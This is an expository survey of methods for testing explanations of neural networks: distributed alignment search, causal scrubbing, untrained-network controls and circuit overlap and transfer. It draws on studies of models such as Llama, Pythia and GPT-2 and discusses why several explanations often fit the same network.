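Choosing the alignment map is the hard part in a real network. A variable could correspond to any neuron, group of neurons or direction in any layer, which gives far too many candidates to try one by one. Researchers used to narrow them down with *probes*, which are small models trained to read a value from activations. But a probe can read information that the network never uses, so it is only a guide to where to intervene.

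Copying whole neurons can also fail when the network does store the information. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that stores two values, each 0 or 1, in two neurons, but with the axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both values. Suppose both values are 0 in the base and 1 in the source. Copying the first neuron should change one value to 1 and leave the other at 0. Instead, the values become about 1.20 and 0.44. After rotating the axes back by 20 degrees, one can change either value without affecting the other.

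*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation. The researcher chooses a layer, a position in the text and a number of dimensions $k$. DAS then looks for a $k$-dimensional subspace, a set of $k$ directions at right angles to one another, that holds the variable. If $h_o$ is the activation vector on the base input and $h_c$ the one on the source, the intervention replaces $h_o$ with

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o)$$

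The columns of the matrix $R$ are the $k$ directions, and $R^{\top}h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along them. The formula replaces that part of the base vector with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts $R$ so that the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then computes IIA on input pairs not used in training.

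DAS searches for a subspace that makes the explanation succeed, so a high score on the training pairs is weak evidence for the explanation. Even a high score on new pairs can mislead if the map is flexible enough to make a wrong explanation fit. But the swap changes the network's output, so DAS, unlike a probe, cannot succeed by finding information that has no effect on the answer.

The method has worked on models with billions of parameters. Zhang describes a 2023 extension, Boundless DAS, that also learns choices the original made by brute-force search. Researchers used it to find yes-or-no variables in the language model Alpaca as it solved a simple numerical problem.

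### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that the model represents the months in a circle. A natural explanation is that the model starts at August and moves six steps round the circle. Another is that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The two explanations agree on the answer to every such question, like the two ways of adding three numbers.

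Feucht and colleagues asked the model 288 questions, pairing every month with every offset from 1 to 24. The model was always right when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but it was right only 55% of the time when the sum was above 12. The circular explanation doesn't account for this gap, because going from November to March is the same move around a circle as going from January to May.

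They then looked for three variables with DAS: the starting month, the offset and the answer. They did the same for days of the week, hours of the day, and plain sums such as "6+8=". For each task, they used 4,096 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, 3,584 for training and 512 for testing. To test the starting month, for example, they copied its subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should change the answer to December. The best results were all at the last token in layer 18, on either side of the MLP block:

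| Task | IIA, starting value (before MLP) | IIA, offset (before MLP) | IIA, answer (after MLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For the calendar and clock questions, the model represents both inputs just before this MLP block and the answer just after it. The IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points after the block, which suggests that the block combines the inputs. The evidence is weaker for plain addition, where DAS could not cleanly separate the two numbers. All the scores may be slightly too high, because Feucht and colleagues used scores on the test pairs to choose the number of dimensions for each subspace.

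These figures show where the calculation happens but not which calculation it is, since both explanations include a starting month, an offset and an answer. To decide between them, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from a question about months into an unrelated addition prompt. If the model had computed 14 as a step towards the answer, February, the addition prompt should now produce 14.

After the swap, the model produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never produced a month. When two questions had the same answer but different sums, the model produced different numbers. For example, when the answer was September, it produced 9 if the sum was 9 and 21 if the sum was 21. Even on questions the model got wrong without the swap, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30, it produced the correct sum after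 the swap in 63% of cases. Many of its mistakes therefore seem to come from converting the sum back to a month.

Swaps in the other direction worked less reliably. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, a successful swap would make the model answer "February". These swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time in each of the three tasks, and for months they succeeded about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. Together, the swaps in both directions are good evidence that the model computes an ordinary sum and uses it, but their success rates are too far from 100% to show that it has no other way of getting the answer.

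Feucht and colleagues also matched the sum to 28 individual neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP, that write mostly into the subspace for the answer to an addition problem. Disabling them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the block cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group computes the sum's position in its own cycle. For 18 + 4, the group with a cycle of 5 gives 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. These cycles suit decimal numbers, but none matches the 12 months of the year or the 7 days of the week.

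The weekday results need more caution because Feucht and colleagues chose how to match days to numbers after seeing the model's outputs, which makes a match less convincing. Copying weekday questions into addition prompts gave sums that were too high by four, so they assumed the same shift when they made swaps in the other direction. In a separate experiment, they counted Saturday as 0 because this gave the most consistent results. They call this part of their results messy and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days.

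The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how the model turns 14 into February.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change a variable's value and check that the output changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead keeps every value in the explanation the same, changes everything else, and checks that the output does not change.

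The researcher again writes the explanation as a causal model and says which part of the network corresponds to each variable. The researcher also chooses a measure of the behaviour, such as the network's loss, which is high when its predictions are poor. The steps below test the explanation that a network adds $a$ and $b$ first.

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (1, 2, 3). Here $S = 3$ and $c = 3$.
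2. Start at the output. For each part that feeds into it and that the explanation says matters, draw a new input on which the corresponding variable has the same value. For $S$, this could be (0, 3, 9), where $a + b$ is also 3. For $c$, it could be (8, 6, 3).
3. Work backwards and do the same for whatever feeds into those parts. The part that holds $S$ takes its $a$ from another input with $a = 0$, and its $b$ from another with $b = 3$.
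4. Wherever the explanation says that something does not matter, use its activation on a random input.
5. Compute the output from all these replacements and record the measure of behaviour.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs, and compare the average with the network's normal average.

If the explanation is right, the network still outputs 6. Suppose instead that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first, so that the part labelled $S$ really holds $b + c$ and the part labelled $c$ holds $a$. The replacements in step 2 alone would change the answer to 12 + 8 = 20.

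Redwood Research replaces a part's activation with one from a random other input because saying that a part does not matter usually means that it carries no relevant information about the current input. The replacement keeps the usual range of values but removes any connection with the current input. Setting the part to zero or to its average instead tests whether the network could do without it, and can put the network in a state that it never reaches on real inputs.

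Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. In the explanation they tested, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, and another head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Testing such an explanation with scrubbing requires specifying which inputs it treats as equivalent at each point, but not how a head encodes "balanced so far".

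Causal scrubbing differs from causal abstraction mainly in that it never intervenes on the explanation. It uses the explanation only to decide which activations may replace which. Geiger and colleagues conclude that scrubbing therefore establishes no correspondence between interventions on the explanation and interventions on the model, and they consider it closer to the usual test of a circuit. Redwood Research also says that the method tests a weaker claim than the full explanation, and that some incorrect explanations will pass.

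Scrubbing can also take much more computation than an interchange intervention, which takes about as much as running the network a few times. Scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, so the network has many more inputs to mix. Its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

### Wrong explanations that pass

No single test catches every wrong explanation. In an Alignment Forum post comparing several tests, Erik shows that each accepts some explanations that another rejects.

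IIA and causal scrubbing compare only outputs, so an explanation can pass either test even if it includes invented steps that never affect the output. In the extreme case, where a network always gives the same answer, any explanation that gives that answer will pass. Full causal abstraction would reject many invented steps because it also compares the intermediate variables, but it requires an explicit translation of their values, which researchers seldom have. An IIA of 100% therefore does not prove that an explanation with several intermediate variables is a causal abstraction of the network.

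Causal scrubbing accepts an explanation in which everything matters. Suppose the explanation of the adding network is that every part stores all three numbers. Replacements can then come only from inputs identical to the reference, so nothing in the network changes and the score is perfect. This explanation would fail under IIA because it never produces a sum. One reader of Erik's post replied that the restriction to unchanged values is not essential to scrubbing, and that nobody had yet written up a version without it.

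Scrubbing compares averages, so it can also miss errors that cancel. If the replacements raise the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lower it by 1 on the other half, the result looks perfect. IIA checks each swap separately and would detect a change in the answers.

IIA can miss errors when researchers change only one variable at a time, as they did in early versions of the method. For example, a network might compute the same yes-or-no answer five times and go with the majority. An explanation that wrongly describes the five copies as having different jobs could still pass, because changing one vote out of five does not change the result. Changing several variables at once, as later versions do, exposes the mistake, and so does causal scrubbing.

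A low score can also be misleading. In Erik's example, a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation describes the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Every step is almost exactly right, but the motion is chaotic, so tiny rounding errors grow until the outputs are completely different. IIA and scrubbing would reject the explanation. Erik's test, *locally consistent abstraction*, would report only a small error because it compares the models one step at a time. It also rejects explanations that include steps the network doesn't perform. However, if a network averages the outputs of two copies of a circuit, the test will often accept an explanation that mentions only one copy.

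One could require an explanation to pass all of these tests. Erik is not sure this would be an improvement, because stricter tests make acceptable explanations harder to find and may require them to cover more of the network. The choice of test depends on the explanation's claim. If the claim is that GPT-2 small avoids whichever name appears in a certain place, the direct check is to change the place and see whether the model avoids a different name. Causal scrubbing never makes that change. It is better suited to checking whether details the explanation leaves out matter, such as the identity of the repeated name once the place is fixed.

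## Why a passed test does not single out one explanation

The tests described so far score one explanation at a time, so they don't show how many others would score as well. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions together allow only one value for it. Most explanations of neural networks are probably not identifiable in this sense.

### Counting the explanations of a very small network

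Nobody can list every candidate explanation of a language model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses networks small enough to search almost completely. One has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation of the network is a combination of logic gates, such as AND and OR, together with the neurons that compute them.

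They searched in both of the directions that researchers use. Starting from circuits, they cut the network down in every possible way, kept each piece that still computed XOR on its own, and looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of its neurons. Starting from algorithms, they wrote two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps, requiring an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. They found more than one answer at every stage:

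| What could be unique | Standard it had to meet | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | No errors on XOR | 85 |
| The reading of one circuit as logic gates | Gates fit the activations | 536 on average |
| The algorithm | IIA of 1 | Both of the two tried |
| The place where an algorithm runs | IIA of 1 | 159, over both algorithms |

That makes about 45,700 explanations of a network with seven neurons, not counting its inputs. More tests of the same kind would not have reduced the number, because XOR has only four inputs and so only 16 pairs of base and source. The explanations are also all at the same level of abstraction. Méloux and colleagues called two of them incompatible if they gave different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons.

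The counts overstate the disagreement, as the full listing for a second XOR network of the same size shows. One of its circuits has 24 readings, some of which differ only in what the last gate would do with a combination of values that no input produces. A bigger difference is in the roles of two neurons. In 12 readings, one stands for "not both inputs are 1" and the other for "neither input is 1", and in the other 12 these roles are swapped. Both versions fit because each neuron has a middle level of activation when exactly one input is 1, and the threshold of a yes-or-no reading can be above or below that level. An explanation with three values would avoid this ambiguity by representing the middle level separately.

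The formulas overlap in a similar way. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 on this second network, and four passed. Two of these were "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which are the same calculation with true and false exchanged in the intermediate steps. Differences in location are harder to dismiss. Two neurons each matched the step "at least one" perfectly, so an analyst would have had no reason to report one rather than the other.

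As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The larger figures are undercounts because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm in exactly one place.

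Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, but only up to about four gates. Training it to a lower error made little difference.

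Another fair objection is that these are toy networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The XOR searches matched each variable to whole neurons. The definition of causal abstraction also allows an alignment map to rewrite a layer's activations first, in any way that can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Every interchange intervention then comes out as the algorithm predicts. The proof has five assumptions:

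- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

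Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in practice. They prove that an untrained transformer almost surely meets the second, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in some language models because they may be unable to produce certain tokens.

To illustrate the proof, suppose we explain the network that adds $a + b + c$ by saying that it first computes $S = a + b$.

1. The map gives each input its own serial number and writes it into every coordinate of the rewritten activations. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs, and reversible because no two inputs share the same activations.
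2. One coordinate stands for $S$. The intervention copies it from the source (4, 5, 7) into the run on the base (1, 2, 3). The rewritten activations now contain two different serial numbers, which never happens in an ordinary run.
3. The map has to turn this mixture back into activations so that the network can continue. Since no ordinary run uses the mixture, the map can turn it into anything. The serial numbers identify both inputs, which settles the explanation's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12. The map therefore picks activations from which the network outputs 12.
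4. For algorithms with more variables, the same construction works layer by layer.

With a different map, the same swap would produce 13, which is what the rival explanation that the network adds $b$ and $c$ first predicts. In both cases the map does the addition, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. Finding it could mean memorizing every input, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether ordinary training produces maps with the same fault. They compared three kinds of map. The most restricted could only select whole neurons, the linear ones could rotate the activations, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), and the non-linear ones were reversible neural networks.

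Their first task, like the shapes task, was to compare two pairs of items. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggested that the intermediate variables were in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. It exceeded 80% even in untrained networks with random weights. But an algorithm that stores the first item unchanged scored about 50% with all three kinds of map, probably because even the non-linear maps were too small for it.

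The same thing happened with indirect object identification (IOI) in Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then gives the name that fits. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not apply to them. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

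In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained one network to compute "($p$ and $q$) or ($q$ and $r$)" and another to compute the equivalent "$q$ and ($p$ or $r$)", where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are three comparisons. They therefore knew which algorithm was right for each network, and they tested both algorithms on both networks. In the layer where they had trained the network to store the variables, the right algorithm scored perfectly with linear maps, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly.

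### Testing on new inputs and restricting the map

Researchers already compute IIA on input pairs not used to train the map, but the choice of pairs matters. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps scored fairly well.

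Holding out whole names is therefore a much better test than holding out sentences, but the researcher must guess what a map might memorize and have enough data to leave some of it out. Passing the test still doesn't rule out rival explanations. Both of the equivalent algorithms above did well on fresh inputs, though each network had been trained on only one of them.

The experiment with known algorithms is good evidence for a different precaution, allowing only linear maps. The main drawback is that a linear map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in clearly non-linear "onion" representations. It reports no known case of this in a pretrained large language model. A low score with linear maps may therefore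 mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the map is too simple, though present evidence makes the second seem less likely for language models.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also succeed when they should not, by combining causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. Rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map, but adding a further linear step made false matches more likely. In one task, the added step let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

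No one has a principled rule for how flexible a map should be. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it, since a complex probe can itself learn the answer instead of finding it in the network. An IIA above the network's own accuracy on the task is a warning sign, because the map must then be supplying some of the answers. This happened in some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even with linear maps.

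*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an exact match still holds after one rewrites the network's activations in new coordinates. The match alone therefore does not show which part of the network holds which variable, and a researcher who makes a claim about a variable's location has to justify it separately. Doing so requires a constructive abstraction, in which each variable has its own part of the network.

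### Untrained networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" as a name for an explanation that a method finds in a system known to contain nothing to explain. It lists examples from probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, all in networks with random weights.

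Its remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks and compare the scores. With $B$ random networks, the p-value of the trained network's score is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to allow a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21. If all 20 reach an IIA of 100%, as Sutter and colleagues' untrained Pythia models did, the p-value is 21/21, or 1. A perfect score on the trained network would then be no evidence for the explanation.

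*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to probes. Researchers often train a probe to read the sentiment of a film review from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers passed. The other layers still contain the information, because much of it is present in the input and survives random layers. Comparing with random networks, rather than with guessing, excludes what was already there and shows what training added.

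The result depends on which weights one randomizes. In an experiment on the locations of places, the control models kept the trained *embeddings* (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and had random weights everywhere else. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe on the last random layer explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better, so the model adds some knowledge of geography to what the embeddings contain.

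Some controls, such as shuffling the labels or randomizing a single block of the model, take very little compute. A full comparison for DAS takes more, because each random network needs its own search for an alignment map. Even a significant result only shows that the score depends on something the network learned. It can't rule out a rival explanation that scores just as well on the trained network, and *The Dead Salmons* itself calls the comparison a low bar.

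### Interchangeable neurons in pretrained models

The finding that a toy network has millions of explanations might not apply to a real language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative explanations in pretrained models of about a billion parameters. The paper starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. A model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" when a group of 18 neurons was removed. Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but removing a smaller group or a completely different one might have had the same effect.

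Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first-step answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced the activations of subsets of them with those from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer "flipped" if the model then scored the first-step answer above the final one. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

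| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flipped the answer | Of these, questions where two non-overlapping subsets each did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Random neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely necessary, and for the *Lion King* question the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. So two analysts could study the same model and question, report groups with no neuron in common, and each support their group with a successful intervention.

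Alternative explanations were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer. In 13 of the 15 cases with a weak preference, two separate groups of neurons could each flip the answer, compared with only 4 of the 13 cases with a strong preference. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. It is plausible, though, because a small change is enough to flip a weak preference, and many groups of neurons can produce a small change.

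A further experiment shows that comparing a group with random neurons is not enough to establish what the group represents. In a smaller Qwen model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result held for reworded questions and new ones. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on *other* capital questions, almost nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so they were supplying a constant signal that the model relies on. There was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Resampling from other questions is an easy control to run, and it would have prevented an analyst from concluding that these neurons represent a city such as Paris.

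The study covers at most 11 questions per model. The alternative groups all come from the 12 neurons chosen for each question, so there may be others that include neurons outside those 12. The groups are not full explanations, because Yavuz did not trace how the neurons connect or what each one computes. Copying activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect is general disruption. Still, the results show that when an intervention on one group of neurons in a real language model succeeds, an intervention on a different group often does too.

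### Reporting every explanation that passes

If several explanations pass, a researcher can report all of them. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates this with a system that copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two places, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Testing a circuit means setting everything outside it to 0. Three circuits pass without errors: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and the two together. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the pair but leaves $A$ and $B$ tied, because they are exactly alike. On this evidence, the right report is that either path is enough.

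Different interventions can show which circuit is right. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets $A$ to 1, the output becomes 1. The circuit with only $B$ predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only $A$. This leaves only the pair, which had been rejected because it was less simple.

Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly. In a large network, it is hard to find the interventions that separate the candidates, because a second path may be active only on certain inputs. Such paths exist in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when the main ones are disabled.

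Stating uncertainty in this way requires more than an error bar on the IIA, which shows only how much the score might change with another sample of swaps. The error bar could be very narrow even if a rival explanation has exactly the same score. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, or at least saying which alternatives remain. This takes one sentence for the two-path system, but no one could read the full list for a network with 910,000 candidates, so someone would have to find what the candidates have in common. Sun and Toneva take a related approach to comparing models. They compare the sets of networks that implement each explanation instead of looking for one correct description.

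Some researchers see no need for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, whose two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Critics of DAS showed that it can work by activating a path the model does not normally use. Its defenders made a similar argument in reply, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. *The Dead Salmons* also accepts that different purposes call for different explanations, but adds that those who believe in one true algorithm still need evidence that singles it out.

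Accepting several explanations is safe only for the uses that someone has tested. In the two-path system, the explanations "the output comes from $A$" and "the output comes from $B$" both predict every ordinary answer correctly. But if a developer relied on the first and disabled $A$ to stop the behaviour, the behaviour would continue unchanged.

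## Comparing two circuits found in the same model

When analysts find two circuits for one behaviour in the same model, they can ask whether the circuits share parts and whether they do the same thing. The two answers can differ, because a network may have several routes to the same output, as the XOR networks did.

### Measuring shared parts

The usual measure is *Jaccard overlap*, also called intersection over union. It is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them, where an edge is a connection from one component to a later one:

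$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 20 contain 180 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11. This is lower than the fraction of its edges that each circuit shares with the other, which is 0.2.

Whether 0.11 is low depends on the size of the network. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and two random sets of 100 edges would on average share less than one. In a network with only 400 edges, two such sets would share about 25, an overlap of about 0.14, so 0.11 would be slightly below chance. The sizes of the circuits matter too. If a 50-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 100-edge one, their overlap is only 0.5.

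The measured overlap between two circuits also depends on whether one counts components or edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared GPT-2 small's circuits for nine simple tasks. Component overlap was at least 0.25 for every pair, but edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15.

A high overlap can also mislead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits out of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Two discovery methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. With that method, disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as disabling its own. The shared parts were mostly MLP blocks that many tasks need, so the overlap revealed little about how the model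 does any one of them.

### Measuring what the circuits do

*Cross-condition transfer* is the most direct test of function. A condition is the kind of input for which an analyst found a circuit, such as a task, a sentence pattern or a type of word. The analyst runs each circuit on the other condition's inputs, replacing whatever the edges outside the circuit carry with values from a corrupted prompt. The score is

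$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ the full model's performance on normal prompts, and $b'$ its performance on corrupted ones. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour. A condition's own circuit often scores below 1, so it makes sense to divide by that score. If the other circuit scores 0.6 and the condition's own circuit 0.8, the relative score is 0.75. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports this figure alongside the overlap of edges.

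Hanna and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.86) between component overlap and transfer across all their pairs of tasks, but moderate overlap predicted little about transfer. One task was to name a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), and another was to name the country of a capital. The circuits for these two tasks had an overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this difference, which probably arose because the category circuit was much larger.

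A second test runs the model with only the edges that the circuits share. If this *shared core* does as well as each full circuit, the behaviour doesn't depend on the edges that differ. A third test uses interchange interventions to copy activations from a source run on one condition into a run on the other. If the model then gives the source run's answer as often as it does when both runs use the same condition, the later layers can use activations from either condition.

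A circuit that works on two tasks may contain a separate mechanism for each, so successful transfer does not prove that the tasks share one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this with addition and a task about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. They then searched for a single circuit on a half-and-half mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit.

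### Circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model needs different circuits to copy rare and common words. In their task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. It should then repeat the target. The words are unrelated in meaning, so changing them doesn't change the task.

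They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training text, from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they drew three separate sets of prompts and found a circuit for each set. They did this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

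The discovery method, ACDC, starts with every edge in the model and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. When either of two routes is enough to produce the output, ACDC can remove one but must then keep the other. Small differences between prompts can determine which route it keeps.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
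|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, a circuit for rare words and a circuit for common words have an overlap of about 0.37, hardly less than two circuits for the *same* frequency band. Word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but most of the difference between circuits comes from repeating the search. An analyst with only one circuit for each band could not see this, and might conclude from the overlap that the model handles rare and common words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such differences in structure without matching differences in function *phantom specialization*.

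In the 1.4B model, one gap is larger than the averages in the table show. Circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Part of this 20-point gap arises because rare words are harder for every circuit. The rare-word circuits scored only about 83% on their own bands, so the common-word circuits fell about 11 points short of them there. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the smaller size of the common-word circuits, which leave out edges that help with rare words.

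The shared core's performance depended on how strictly it was defined. Edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of a full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions is too strict if the model has interchangeable routes, because different circuits may include different routes and the core would then include none of them.

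Swapping activations between bands rather than within them also made almost no difference. In the four larger models, the output matched the source's target in at least 94% of swaps between bands, within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for swaps within a band. But these results come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, by which point the model may already have found the word to copy. The swaps show that the model stores the result in the same form for rare and common words, but it could have reached that result in different ways.

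Frequency does affect when the answer appears. In the 1.4B model, predictions settled about seven layers later for the rarest of the four frequency bands than for the most common. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not explain the delay.

### Whether the tests could have missed a difference

Failing to find different mechanisms means little unless the tests can detect them. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer broke copying but not recall, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. These six models therefore used different components for the two rules.

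The same analysis detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly to new prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of those sizes, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the tests can detect a large difference, but not that they would detect a subtle one, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only models in which the two rules used clearly separate components.

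In the copying experiment, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own condition only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which were statistically significant in all five models. They think these came from how they replaced the activations outside the circuit. When they set those activations to zero instead, the advantage disappeared.

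That check is informative only for the two smallest models, because zeroing reduced the circuits' accuracy to almost nothing in the other three. When they used average activations instead of zeros, the advantage was no longer significant, although it grew to about 5 to 7 points in the three largest models. The experiment therefore makes a large difference between the bands unlikely, but a difference of a few points is still possible.

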